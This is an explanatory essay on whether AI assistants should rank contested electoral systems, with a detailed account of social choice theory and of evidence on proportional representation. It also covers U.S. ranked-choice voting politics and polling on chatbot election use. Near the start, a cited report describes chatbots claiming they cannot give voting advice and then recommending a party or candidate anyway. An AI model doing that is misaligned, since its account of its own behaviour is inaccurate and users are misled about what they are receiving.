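# Should AI assistants rank contested proposals in social choice and institutional design?

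## The question and the kinds of answer an assistant can give

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People ask these assistants which voting system is best, whether a country should adopt proportional representation, or whether it should abolish its upper house. Such questions belong to institutional design, the study of how to arrange public bodies and procedures, and often to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Both fields have results that nobody seriously disputes, but people still disagree about the proposals, partly because they want different things from an election. They therefore also disagree about whether an assistant should rank the proposals at all.

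### Four kinds of answer

In November 2026, the American cities of Honolulu, Irvine and Longmont voted on whether to elect local officials by ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates by preference. Suppose that a week before the vote, an Irvine resident asks an assistant, "Which voting system is best?" The assistant could respond in four ways.

The assistant could refuse. The resident would learn that it takes no position on ballot measures, and perhaps where to find the official voter guide, but nothing about voting systems.

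The assistant could give a balanced survey, which sets out the options and the arguments for and against each without ranking them. The resident would read that supporters of ranked-choice voting think it lets people back a minor candidate without wasting their vote, while opponents think it is harder to follow and slower to count. The survey would treat the other systems the same way.

A conditional ranking orders the proposals according to stated values. For example, an assistant might place ranked-choice voting above the present system for someone who cares most about backing a minor candidate without helping the one they like least, and below it for someone who cares most about a count that each polling place can finish on election night. The Irvine resident has mentioned no values, so the assistant would have to ask for them or give rankings for several possible values.

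A verdict names one proposal as best, or ranks several from best to worst, without making the answer depend on the user's values. "Ranked-choice voting is the best option here" is a verdict, and so is "keep what you have." An answer with reasons and caveats is still a verdict if they don't make the ranking depend on those values.

Some answers combine more than one kind. Marie Erikson, a writer on technology and governance, tested what happens when people ask chatbots how to vote. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

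A conversation can also move from one kind of answer to another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on Taylor, a voter and self-described liberal Democrat who consulted Claude before the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her voter guides and a description of each race. She also wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. This was a conditional ranking because it depended on Taylor's aim, but anyone who saw the recommendation without her question would take it for a verdict.

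Taylor was choosing a candidate, but the Irvine resident is choosing a rule the city will use to choose candidates for years, so a policy that suits one request may not suit the other. Erikson reports that Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal imposed a blanket ban on chatbot voting advice in March 2026, so AI companies no longer decide for themselves whether their chatbots can give it there.

### The systems on offer

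An electoral system is the whole set of rules that turns votes into seats or offices, including the ballot, the districts and the formula. The formula alone, which takes ballots and returns a winner or winners, is the voting rule. Five systems can fill a single office, such as a mayoralty or one district's seat:

- Plurality, or first-past-the-post: each voter names one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins, even with far less than half.
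- Two-round runoff: each voter names one candidate, and if nobody gets a majority, the top two meet in a second election on a later day. France elects its president this way.
- Ranked-choice voting, or instant-runoff voting: voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and move those ballots to their next choice, and they repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still in play.
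- Approval voting: voters mark every candidate they accept, and the one with the most marks wins.
- STAR voting (the letters stand for "score then automatic runoff"): voters score every candidate, usually from 0 to 5. The two with the highest totals go into an automatic runoff, where each ballot counts as one vote for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Proportional representation is a different sort of thing, since it needs several seats to share out. The term covers any system designed to give parties seats in proportion to their votes, and two versions matter most here:

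- List proportional: people vote for parties' lists of candidates, so a party with 30 percent of the vote gets about 30 seats in a chamber of 100.
- Mixed-member proportional, which New Zealand uses: voters choose a local representative and also a party, and seats from the party lists top up the local ones until the whole chamber is proportional. If the party with 30 percent has won 22 local seats, it gets about 8 more from its list.

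The question "Which system is best?" is incomplete even before values come into it, because the answer depends on what is being elected. For example, a city can use proportional representation to elect a council but not a single mayor.

### Why the question is both technical and political

A small example shows how the two sides of the question are related. In *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting*, Skinner (2026) of Newsweek explains the ranked-choice procedure with four candidates, here called A, B, C and D, who take 45, 40, 10 and 5 percent of first choices. A would win under plurality. Ranked-choice voting eliminates D first, and if all of D's voters put B second, B draws level with A at 45 percent. C is eliminated next, and if 6 of C's 10 percentage points go to B and 4 to A, B wins 51 to 49.

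Everything in that paragraph is arithmetic, so an assistant's answer would be either right or wrong. Social choice theorists have proved much more general results about which properties each voting rule has. Other parts of the question are factual but can't be proved mathematically, such as how many voters misunderstand a ranked ballot or what new counting equipment costs. When Ohio's legislature debated a ban on ranked-choice voting in early 2026, Representative Sharon Ray, a Republican who supported the ban, argued that the software update would be expensive and that counties with older machines would probably have to replace them. An assistant could check her claims against purchase records.

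Another question is who should have won. Vice President JD Vance told reporters in October 2026, in remarks that Skinner quotes, that "the person who wins the most votes should win." In the example, A has the most first choices, but B has the most votes once the choice narrows to two. Both can claim "the most votes", and which total should decide depends on what an election is for, which cannot be settled by more counting. The Ohio debate also included a disagreement of this kind. Mia Lewis of Common Cause Ohio, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would discourage local governments from trying a system that might suit their communities better. Her objection appeals to local self-government, so it cannot be resolved by working out the price of voting machines.

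The people who argue about electoral systems also have something at stake. A party can lose seats when the rule changes, and politicians who won under the old rule have a reason to keep it. Someone with that motive may still make a sound argument about cost or clarity.

### Ranked-choice voting in the United States

Florida and Tennessee became the first American states to ban ranked-choice voting in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *More states banned ranked-choice voting in 2024 than any other year*. Three states followed in 2023, six in 2024, six in 2025, and Indiana and Ohio in early 2026, bringing the total to 19. Skinner still counted 19 at the end of October 2026. Alaska, Maine and Hawaii use the system for at least some statewide elections, and some other states allow it locally.

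The bans have come overwhelmingly from Republicans. According to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026), the party held both legislative chambers in all 19 states at the time, and the governorship in all but Kansas and Kentucky, which had Democratic governors. In the Ohio House, 63 Republicans and 2 Democrats voted for the ban, and 27 Democrats voted against it. Ohio's constitution still lets cities adopt the system, but under the new law a city that does so loses its distributions from the state's local government fund. Nationally, however, Ballotpedia had counted more bills to allow or require ranked-choice voting (43) than to prohibit or repeal it (20) in 2026 by mid-March.

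Voters divide along similar lines. *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs, compares the November 2024 referendums with the presidential vote. Across eight states and five municipalities, support for ranked-choice voting was lower where Donald Trump's share of the vote was higher. These results are for places, so we can't infer from them why any individual voted as they did. But they suggest that many Americans will hear a verdict on ranked-choice voting as partisan, whatever the reasoning behind it.

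FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, which its president, Meredith Sumpter, presents as a way to get "a government that puts people above politics". The Foundation for Government Accountability campaigns for bans, and its *Exposing Myths and Acknowledging Reality Shows Why States Should Ban Ranked-Choice Voting* treats the case for the system as a set of myths that the Left has spread. Trump has called the system a "TOTAL DEMOCRAT SCAM".

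The Democratic Party's own leadership is less keen than that phrase implies. In August 2026 the Democratic National Committee was preparing to ban ranked-choice voting from its 2028 presidential primaries, even in states whose voters had approved it, which put both national party committees on the same side (Griffiths, 2026, *It's Official*). A week later the committee dropped the plan after a backlash from party members and reformers (Griffiths, 2026, *DNC Backs Down on Ranked Choice Voting Ban After Backlash*). So the parties oppose each other in most legislatures, but party organisations are also in dispute with people who want to weaken their control.

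Ranked choice voting has a mixed record at the ballot box. Alaska's voters adopted it in 2020 and came within 0.2 percentage points of repealing it in 2024. In November 2026 they rejected a second repeal attempt (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*, NPR), by the system's largest margin yet according to FairVote (Oberstaedt and Buskey, 2026, *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row*). Longmont, Colorado, adopted it the same month. Honolulu rejected it, and the measure in Irvine was ahead in the early count, according to an article published the morning after the vote (Winger, 2026, *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*).

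*Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026*, a FairVote press release of 5 November (Mantell, 2026), put the system on pace to win 36 of its last 38 city ballot measures. *A big night for ranked choice voting* (Sumpter, 2026) counts 10 cities using it in 2016 and expects more than 50 cities, counties and states, home to over 17 million people, once the 2026 results are final. Statewide measures have gone less well. In November 2024 voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected statewide adoption, and Missouri's voters approved a ban. An assistant could therefore tell the Irvine resident that ranked-choice voting is "spreading" or "in retreat" and support either description with true figures, although the system's overall reach has grown since 2016.

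### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). But only 8 percent of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in mid-October 2026 said they were using them for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That share of all American adults is roughly 20 million people.

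The National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put the share of adults who have used AI for election-related information much higher, at 40 percent. The Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton group, audited ChatGPT's answers just before the midterms. Its paper, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), compares the two figures and attributes the gap to how the pollsters ask the question.

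That is plausible, because the questions differ in several ways. Pew asked about current use of chatbots for one year's elections. "Have used" includes past use, and "AI" can include the summaries that search engines print above their results, which six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues they read. Other polls with different wording give figures that are in between or higher. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56 percent of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent do so at least occasionally. The low figure is probably the better guide to how many people deliberately consult an assistant about a coming vote, and the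 high ones to how many see any AI-written political information.

Fewer still want a recommendation. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40 percent of those users had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. That is about 3 percent of all U.S. adults. Before Britain's local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote and one in seven were open to it, according to Erikson. In the United States, 63 percent of people told Verasight that they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate.

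All of these polls are about candidates, parties or politics in general. The number of people who ask an assistant to compare electoral systems is unknown, but surely smaller.

### Three positions

There are three main positions on what the assistant should tell those who do ask. The first is that it should withhold a verdict on contested proposals, usually by giving a balanced survey and sometimes by refusing. The second is that it should give a verdict whenever the theorems and the evidence favour one proposal. The third is that it should rank proposals only by values the user has stated.

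## What social choice theory settles about electoral systems and what it leaves to values

An assistant can rank electoral systems correctly only to the extent that the question has a correct answer. An election small enough to count by hand shows how much of the question arithmetic can settle.

### One electorate, three winners

Suppose that 100 people vote and there are three candidates: L on the left, C in the centre and R on the right.

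| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | C | R |
| 35 | R | C | L |
| 25 | C | R | L |

L wins under plurality, with 40 votes to 35 for R and 25 for C. Under ranked-choice voting, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, all 25 of C's ballots move to R, and R beats L by 60 to 40. R also beats L in a two-round runoff, provided nobody changes their mind between rounds.

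Yet C would beat either rival in a two-way vote. C would beat L by 60 to 40, because the groups of 35 and 25 prefer C, and would beat R by 65 to 35, because the groups of 40 and 25 prefer C. Theorists call such a candidate the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. L would lose to either rival, which makes L the Condorcet loser. A Condorcet rule is any voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so it would elect C here.

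Approval voting can elect any of the three. If everybody approves only their favourite, L wins with 40. If everybody approves their top two, C wins with 100, against 60 for R and 40 for L. If only C's supporters add their second choice, R wins with 60. All these ballots are honest, because nobody approves a candidate while leaving out one they like better. The rankings don't contain enough information to decide an approval election. STAR voting also needs more than the rankings, but its result here is less sensitive to how voters fill in their ballots. If everybody gives 5 points to their favourite, none to their last choice and 2, 3 or 4 to the candidate in between, C reaches the runoff and beats R by 65 to 35.

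Without L on the ranked-choice ballot, C beats R, because L's 40 supporters have C as their next choice. L is therefore a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. L's own supporters are worse off when L runs, because they get R, their last choice, instead of C.

FairVote's *Single-winner Voting Method Comparison Chart* rates ranked-choice voting's resistance to spoilers as "high" and plurality's as "low". The high rating has some basis, because removing the candidate who would drop out first under ranked-choice voting never changes the winner. A lone minor candidate with a few percent of the vote therefore can't spoil the race. Spoilers can still occur when three candidates are all strong.

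*Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) analyses the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the U.S. House. Nick Begich, a Republican, would have beaten each rival one to one, but he was eliminated because he had the fewest first choices. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, then beat the other Republican, Sarah Palin. Palin was a spoiler, because Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin had not run.

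Plurality can even elect the Condorcet loser, as it does in the example. *Preventing Social Disappointment in Elections* (2018) gives James Buckley's 1970 election to the U.S. Senate from New York as a real case. He won although his two more liberal opponents together took 60 percent of the vote. Because voters did not rank the candidates, we can only infer that Buckley would have lost to either opponent alone, but the inference is reasonable. Ranked-choice voting, the two-round runoff and STAR all finish with a contest between two candidates, which a Condorcet loser would lose.

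L, R and C each have a claim to win the 100-voter election. L has the most first choices, R has a majority over L, and C would beat any other candidate one to one. A primer from the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government argues for electing the candidate in C's position, on the ground that this reflects voters' preferences better than the common rules do. Others think the strength of those preferences matters too. If L's supporters adore L and can barely tolerate C, while everyone else is close to indifferent, a rule based only on who beats whom will not take that difference into account.

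Even theorists who agree on comparing candidates in pairs disagree about what to count. Condorcet counted the head-to-head contests each candidate wins, while Jean-Charles de Borda counted the votes each candidate gets across all of them. The two methods can choose different winners, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate between them as unsettled.

### Arrow's theorem

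Every rule so far has something against it, so it is natural to look for one that has nothing. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved that no such rule exists, given a particular list of faults. He considered procedures that take a ranking from each person and return one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

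- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
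- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of any two alternatives depends only on how each person orders those two.

Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two alternatives and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Two familiar procedures show how the conditions conflict. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence but fails social ordering. If one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. Plurality never produces a cycle, but it fails independence. In the 100-voter election, it places L above C by 40 votes to 25. Suppose R's 35 supporters lose faith in R and now rank C, L, R. C then has 60 first choices and finishes above L, even though no voter has changed their mind about L and C.

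Voting rules that fail Arrow's conditions can still differ in which condition they fail, how often, and how much harm the failure does. The theorem leaves these differences open, so it doesn't imply that all voting rules are equally good or equally hopeless, as people often think. For example, a rule that elected whoever had the fewest votes would fail Arrow's conditions, as plurality does, but nobody thinks it is as good as plurality.

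It also doesn't imply that any given election will go wrong. In the 100-voter election, the candidates sit on a line from left to right and each voter prefers candidates closer to their own position, so nobody ranks C last. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting between pairs produces no cycle when preferences have this shape. *Proportional representation primer* (Kaminski 2026) calls the condition "empirically plausible" and treats Black's result as a notable exception to the negative theorems.

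Arrow's theorem also does not cover ballots that carry more than a ranking, such as approval and STAR ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes grades as an "escape" from Arrow's result. But adding up grades makes sense only if one voter's 4 means roughly the same as another's, and Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. Voters may also regrade the remaining candidates when one withdraws, in which case grading no longer prevents spoilers.

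Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others answer that a reasonable procedure need not meet all five of Arrow's conditions, which Arrow called "value judgments". His proof that the conditions conflict is beyond dispute, but it doesn't determine which to give up.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about tactical voting. It covers rules that accept any ranking from each voter, always name a single winner without using chance, and can elect any of at least three candidates. Every such rule either has a dictator, meaning a voter who always gets whichever possible winner they rank highest, or sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

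Under ranked-choice voting, if eight of L's supporters insincerely put C first, the first choices become 35 for R, 33 for C and 32 for L. L drops out and C beats R by 65 to 35, an outcome L's supporters prefer to a win for R. If only seven switched, C would still drop out, so the eighth voter changes the winner. Under plurality, six of C's supporters can stop L from winning by voting for R.

The same problem affects approval and STAR voting, even though their ballots aren't rankings. Gibbard proved a wider result that covers them: with three or more possible winners and no dictator, some voter will have no ballot that is best however everyone else votes. In the approval election, L's supporters do best to mark only L if the others mark only their favourites, but to mark C as well if C's supporters also mark R.

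*Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) summarizes the theorem as the claim that only dictatorship is strategy-proof when there are more than two candidates. That is a fair summary, but the theorem establishes only that any other rule gives voters an opportunity to vote strategically in at least some situations. It does not establish how often such opportunities arise, whether voters have the polling information to spot them, or whether using them makes the result worse, and the answers may differ between rules.

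The evidence on those questions is mixed. FairVote's chart rates ranked-choice voting high on resistance to strategic voting, and both plurality and approval voting low. The 2020 paper, however, cites an experiment with New York University students suggesting that plurality is less open to manipulation than approval voting. An assistant misuses the theorem if it answers that "every system can be gamed, so it makes no difference."

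### Monotonicity, participation and clones

Theorists also test rules one property at a time. Three criteria come up often in arguments about reform.

A rule is monotonic if ranking or scoring the winner higher, and changing nothing else, never makes that candidate lose. Ranked-choice voting lacks this property. Suppose 39 voters rank X first, 26 rank Z first and X second, and 35 rank Y first, of whom 25 put Z second and 10 put X second. Z has the fewest first choices and drops out, and X beats Y by 65 to 35. But X loses if the 10 Y voters who had X second move X up to first. X then has 49 first choices, Z has 26 and Y has 25, so Y drops out instead of Z. Y's 25 ballots go to Z, and Z beats X by 51 to 49.

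Participation means that a voter never does worse by casting an honest ballot than by staying at home. Ranked-choice voting also fails this criterion, as the first example shows. If 16 of L's supporters had stayed at home, L would have had 24 first choices to C's 25 and would have dropped out. C would then have beaten R by 49 to 35, whereas R, the last choice of those 16 people, won when they voted.

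Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone neither helps nor harms its group and does not change which of the other candidates wins. If two clones with 20 first choices each replace L, plurality elects R instead of L, because the left splits its vote. Ranked-choice voting elects R in both cases. After the split, one clone is eliminated, its 20 ballots transfer to the other, and the count continues as it would have with L alone.

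| Rule | Monotonicity | Participation | Independence of clones | Always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two-round runoff | No | No | No | No |
| Ranked-choice voting | No | No | Yes | No |
| Approval voting | Yes | Yes | Yes, if voters mark clones alike | No |
| STAR voting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Condorcet rules | Some | No, with four or more candidates | Some | Yes |

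The entry for Condorcet rules under participation comes from another impossibility result, which the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988. With four or more candidates and enough voters, no rule can both always elect the Condorcet winner and satisfy participation.

Counting the "yes" entries would be a poor way to choose a rule, because a rare failure matters less than a frequent one. Plurality has as many "yes" entries as any single rule except approval voting, and more than ranked-choice voting. But vote-splitting is common under plurality, while Kaminski judges that ranked-choice voting's failures of monotonicity and participation are infrequent in practice, at least in the version that fills several seats.

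Which criteria to list is also a choice. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, says it put the criteria it believes most important to U.S. voters at the top of its chart. Near the top is later-no-harm, which requires that supporting a second candidate never hurts your first. Ranked-choice voting meets this criterion, but approval voting doesn't. In the 100-voter election, L wins if all voters approve only their favourite, but loses if L's supporters also approve C. The Condorcet-winner criterion, which ranked-choice voting fails, is near the bottom. The chart's entries are accurate, but no theorem determines how much each criterion should count.

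### What electoral systems do to legislatures

For a legislature, the most important number is usually how many seats each district has. Kaminski's rule of thumb is that in a district with M seats, a party needs about 1/(M + 1) of the vote to be sure of winning one. That is 50 percent with one seat, 17 percent with five and 9 percent with ten. A candidate can win a single seat with much less than 50 percent, though, if the opposition is divided.

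Sharing out seats has its own paradoxes. In 1880 the chief clerk of the U.S. Census Bureau noticed that, under the formula then in use, Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300. Michel Balinski and H. Peyton Young later proved that no formula can always give every party its exact share rounded up or down and also guarantee that a party gaining votes never loses a seat to one that is losing them. (Kaminski states the theorem with a growing chamber in place of changing votes, but Balinski and Young had found a formula that keeps every party within its rounded share and never takes a seat from a party because the chamber grew.) These defects move a seat or two, while district size and legal thresholds can move dozens.

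The best-known regularity, called Duverger's law after the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, is that plurality voting in single-seat districts favours two parties, while proportional representation is associated with more. Small parties win few seats under plurality, and voters who expect this switch to a party with a better chance. Kaminski considers the pattern robust within districts, but it doesn't always hold nationally. Britain and India both elect by plurality and have more than two significant parties.

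Political scientists often describe the choice between proportional systems and single-seat districts as a trade-off. Proportional systems produce a parliament that resembles the electorate, while single-seat districts tend to produce one-party governments that voters can hold responsible. In *The Electoral Sweet Spot*, Carey and Hix (2011) asked whether a country has to give up as much representativeness as it gains in accountability, or the reverse. They collected data on 609 elections held between 1945 and 2006 in 81 democracies.

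They measured the mismatch between votes and seats by Gallagher's index, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum (v_i - s_i)^2}$, where $v_i$ and $s_i$ are each party's percentages of votes and seats. If three parties win 40, 35 and 25 percent of the vote and get 60, 35 and 5 percent of the seats, the index is 20. They also used the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares and so gives large parties more weight than small ones. It is about 2.1 for that parliament, because the party with 5 percent of seats hardly counts.

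Average disproportionality was 11.9 with single-seat districts and 5.3 where the median district had four to six seats. It fell little further in larger districts, averaging 3.0 even above 20 seats. With other differences between countries held constant, moving from single seats to four to six achieved about three-quarters of the possible reduction in disproportionality, but only about half of the possible increase in the effective number of parties and less than a third of the possible increase in the number of parties in government. Carey and Hix concluded that districts of roughly four to eight seats provide most of the gain in representation with a modest loss of accountability.

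Carey and Hix measure accountability by counting the parties in the legislature and in the first cabinet after the election. They don't directly measure whether voters manage to remove a bad government. They defined a good outcome as better than the median on each of four measures, two for representation and two for accountability. Meeting all four at once was rare. Even at the best district size, the predicted chance was only just above 10 percent.

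The case for reading these figures as causal is strong for disproportionality, because the arithmetic explains how more seats per district let smaller parties in. It is weaker for parties and governments, because countries choose their electoral systems. Kaminski describes research arguing that the influence runs partly the other way, with countries adopting proportional representation because they already have many parties. By one historical account, established parties in early twentieth-century Europe adopted it to protect themselves from the rise of the socialists.

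Carey and Hix accept that the broad choice between systems may have such origins, but argue that district size is a technical detail that often depends on which experts a government consulted. That defence works for the difference between five seats and fifteen, but less well for the step from one seat to five, where most of the benefit lies, because that step is itself the broad choice between systems.

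They also compared each country with itself as its rules changed. The effects on disproportionality and on the number of parties in the legislature remained, but the effect on the number of parties in government disappeared. Few countries change their district sizes much, so these comparisons draw on less variation than comparisons between countries.

Labbé St-Vincent, Blais and Pilet (2016) tested Carey and Hix's result in a laboratory experiment in Brussels and Montreal, which avoids the problem of countries choosing their own rules. Moderate district sizes were slightly more likely to produce a good outcome on both proportionality and the number of parties, though the probability remained low. This supports the direction of Carey and Hix's result but suggests that nobody should expect too much from it.

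Turnout offers a better natural test, because 18 of 25 Swiss cantons adopted proportional representation at different times between 1890 and 1950. Kaminski reports that Christina Gathmann found an average rise of 14 percentage points in turnout for cantonal parliamentary elections. Comparisons across countries suggest a rise of about 5 points, although some countries with proportional representation also make voting compulsory. But Kaminski also reports his own finding with Jarosław Flis that open party lists in Polish local elections produced about 13 percentage points more "faulty" votes than single-seat districts did. They counted as faulty both spoiled ballots and votes that people cast for a party or candidate merely because it came first on the paper.

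A system's label can also mislead. Poland used proportional representation in its 1993 election, but so many conservative parties fell below the thresholds that two post-Communist parties won 65.9 percent of the seats with 35.8 percent of the vote. When a user asks whether proportional representation would work in their country, an assistant should therefore explain thresholds and district sizes first.

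### How experts rank the systems

If neither theorems nor data produce a complete ranking, perhaps the people who know both can. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports a vote by 22 specialists in voting procedures at the end of a 2010 workshop in Normandy. They were choosing a rule for electing the mayor of their own town, and each could approve as many of 18 rules as they liked.

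Approval voting came first with 15 approvals, and ranked-choice voting came second with 10. Two Condorcet rules followed, Copeland's with 9 and Kemeny's with 8. The two-round runoff received 6, and plurality received none.

*Conquering the Multiverse* (2025), a work on a newer voting rule, cites the poll as evidence that social choice experts agree plurality is a bad choice for democratic elections. The poll is weaker evidence than this citation suggests. The participants wrote the list of rules on a paper board and voted with little time to think. Some imagined a town's whole electorate choosing the mayor, while others imagined a city council choosing. Two were active campaigners for ranked-choice voting in Britain. William Zwicker, who had suggested the vote, wrote afterwards that approving many rules reflected his real indecision and was also the best strategy for "making plurality look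 bad".

How the voters were selected probably explains part of the result. People who spend their careers studying the paradoxes of voting rules are likely to weigh those paradoxes heavily, and plurality has some of the worst. Their background also meant that they were all familiar with approval voting. But selection doesn't explain everything, because these theorists disagreed deeply about principles and still gave plurality no votes.

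Laslier, who thinks that the strength of preferences should count, ranked range voting (in which voters score the candidates and the highest total wins) first of the 18 rules. Dan Felsenthal, who thinks that a Condorcet winner must always win, ranked it last. Neither approved of plurality, and a shared theory can't explain that agreement. Plurality received no approvals, but not everyone considered it the worst rule. Felsenthal ranked it above approval voting, which won the poll. Nicholas Miller, who approved only approval voting and Copeland's rule, added that plurality "works perfectly well" in most American general elections between parties, since they usually have only two serious candidates.

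The poll is therefore decent evidence that voting theorists would reject plurality for choosing a mayor from several candidates, but poor evidence for any ranking of the alternatives. It has no bearing on how to elect a parliament.

For *Expert Opinion on Electoral Systems*, a survey published in 2005, Shaun Bowler, David Farrell and Robin Pettitt asked academic specialists in electoral systems which ones they preferred. Mixed-member proportional came first, followed by the single transferable vote, the form of ranked-choice voting that fills several seats at once.

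Selection is harder to rule out here. Someone content with plurality has less reason to make a career of studying the alternatives, and someone who values one-party government could know the same facts as the specialists and rank the systems differently. Carey and Hix write that many scholars in the field "harbor strong preferences" for one type of system, even though they routinely teach that trade-offs are inevitable. We can't tell from a table of specialists' preferences whether they have learned something other people haven't or want different things from elections.

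Their favourite, the mixed-member system, has also run into problems since then. A party can win more local seats than its share of the vote entitles it to, and restoring proportionality then takes extra seats. Kaminski notes that Germany's parliament had grown from a standard 598 members to 736 by 2021. Parties in several countries, including Albania, Lesotho and South Korea, have also set up decoy parties to collect list seats that the main party could not have won. The system has worked better in New Zealand, and there may be remedies, but an assistant that relied only on the 2005 ranking would miss these problems.

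### Proof, evidence and purpose

Claims about electoral systems fall into three groups, and people often present a claim from one group as if it belonged to another.

Some claims about electoral systems have been proved, such as that ranked-choice voting can eliminate a candidate who would have beaten every other candidate head-to-head, and that under approval voting a winner can never lose by gaining approvals. An assistant should state these results without hedging, whichever campaign they help. Most of them are about what can happen. Ranked-choice voting has been proved capable of failing monotonicity, but whether it regularly does is a factual question that requires election data.

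Other claims rest on evidence, which is stronger for some than for others. The finding that larger districts make parliaments more proportional is about as secure as any in political science. Larger districts very likely also bring in more parties, though the size of the effect is uncertain because countries with many parties tend to choose such systems. There is good evidence from Switzerland that proportional representation raises turnout, but the Swiss figure may not apply to a country with different parties and habits. The evidence that proportional representation makes governments less accountable is weaker still, since much of it is a count of parties from which researchers infer accountability.

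The remaining claims depend on what one wants elections to do. They include claims about whether C should beat R and whether 51 people with a mild preference should outvote 49 with a strong one. More data could help a voter understand the drawbacks of each answer, but someone who knew all the drawbacks could still choose either answer.

Many recommendations combine a mathematical fact, an empirical estimate and a value judgment. Carey and Hix headed their conclusion "Small Multimember Districts Are Best". The mathematical fact is that a party with a fifth of the vote can be sure of a seat in a five-seat district but not in a single-seat one. The estimate is that moving from one seat to about five adds one effective party to parliament and half a party to the government, though there are real doubts about whether district size causes the increase. "Best" then follows for someone who values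 a representative parliament and simple coalitions about equally. Someone who cares only about proportionality should prefer larger districts, and someone who wants single-party government has reason to keep single-seat districts.

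## The case for withholding a verdict

An assistant can withhold a verdict without being vague. In the strongest version of this view, it tells the Irvine resident everything theorists have proved and everything the evidence supports, including facts that embarrass either campaign. It also explains which parts of the choice depend on what the resident wants from an election, but it doesn't say which option is better. The arguments for stopping there are mostly about who should make the final judgment.

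### People's own opinions

Any ranking of serious electoral systems depends on how much weight each goal gets, such as having a proportional parliament compared with having a government that voters can remove in a single election. Carey and Hix's conclusion that small multi-seat districts are best depends on valuing both. If the user hasn't said how to weigh these goals, an assistant that gives a verdict has to use its own weights.

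The argument from autonomy adds the premise that citizens should decide for themselves how much weight to give each consideration in a political question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, states nearly the same premise: "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity." OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the company's aim as helping people "make up their own minds".

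The autonomy argument is strongest where users are least likely to ask a second question. People can take advice and remain autonomous. Someone who asks a well-read friend how to vote on a ballot measure, hears the reasons and agrees has still formed an opinion. The same is true of a user who agrees with an assistant's verdict after seeing how it weighted the criteria, because the user could have objected to the weights. The comparison is less convincing for a user who reads only "ranked-choice voting is the best option here" and closes the window.

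### Knowledge and authority

The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that superior knowledge does not entitle anyone to decide. He calls the inference from "she knows best" to "she should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His argument would apply to a model even if it knew more about electoral systems than nearly everyone who consults it.

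Estlund breaks the case for rule by the knowledgeable into three claims. There are better and worse answers to political questions, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge gives them a right to rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. In his view, one person may have authority over another only if the justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. He adds that even a well-chosen group of experts may share biases that nobody has yet identified, and these could do more harm than their expertise does good.

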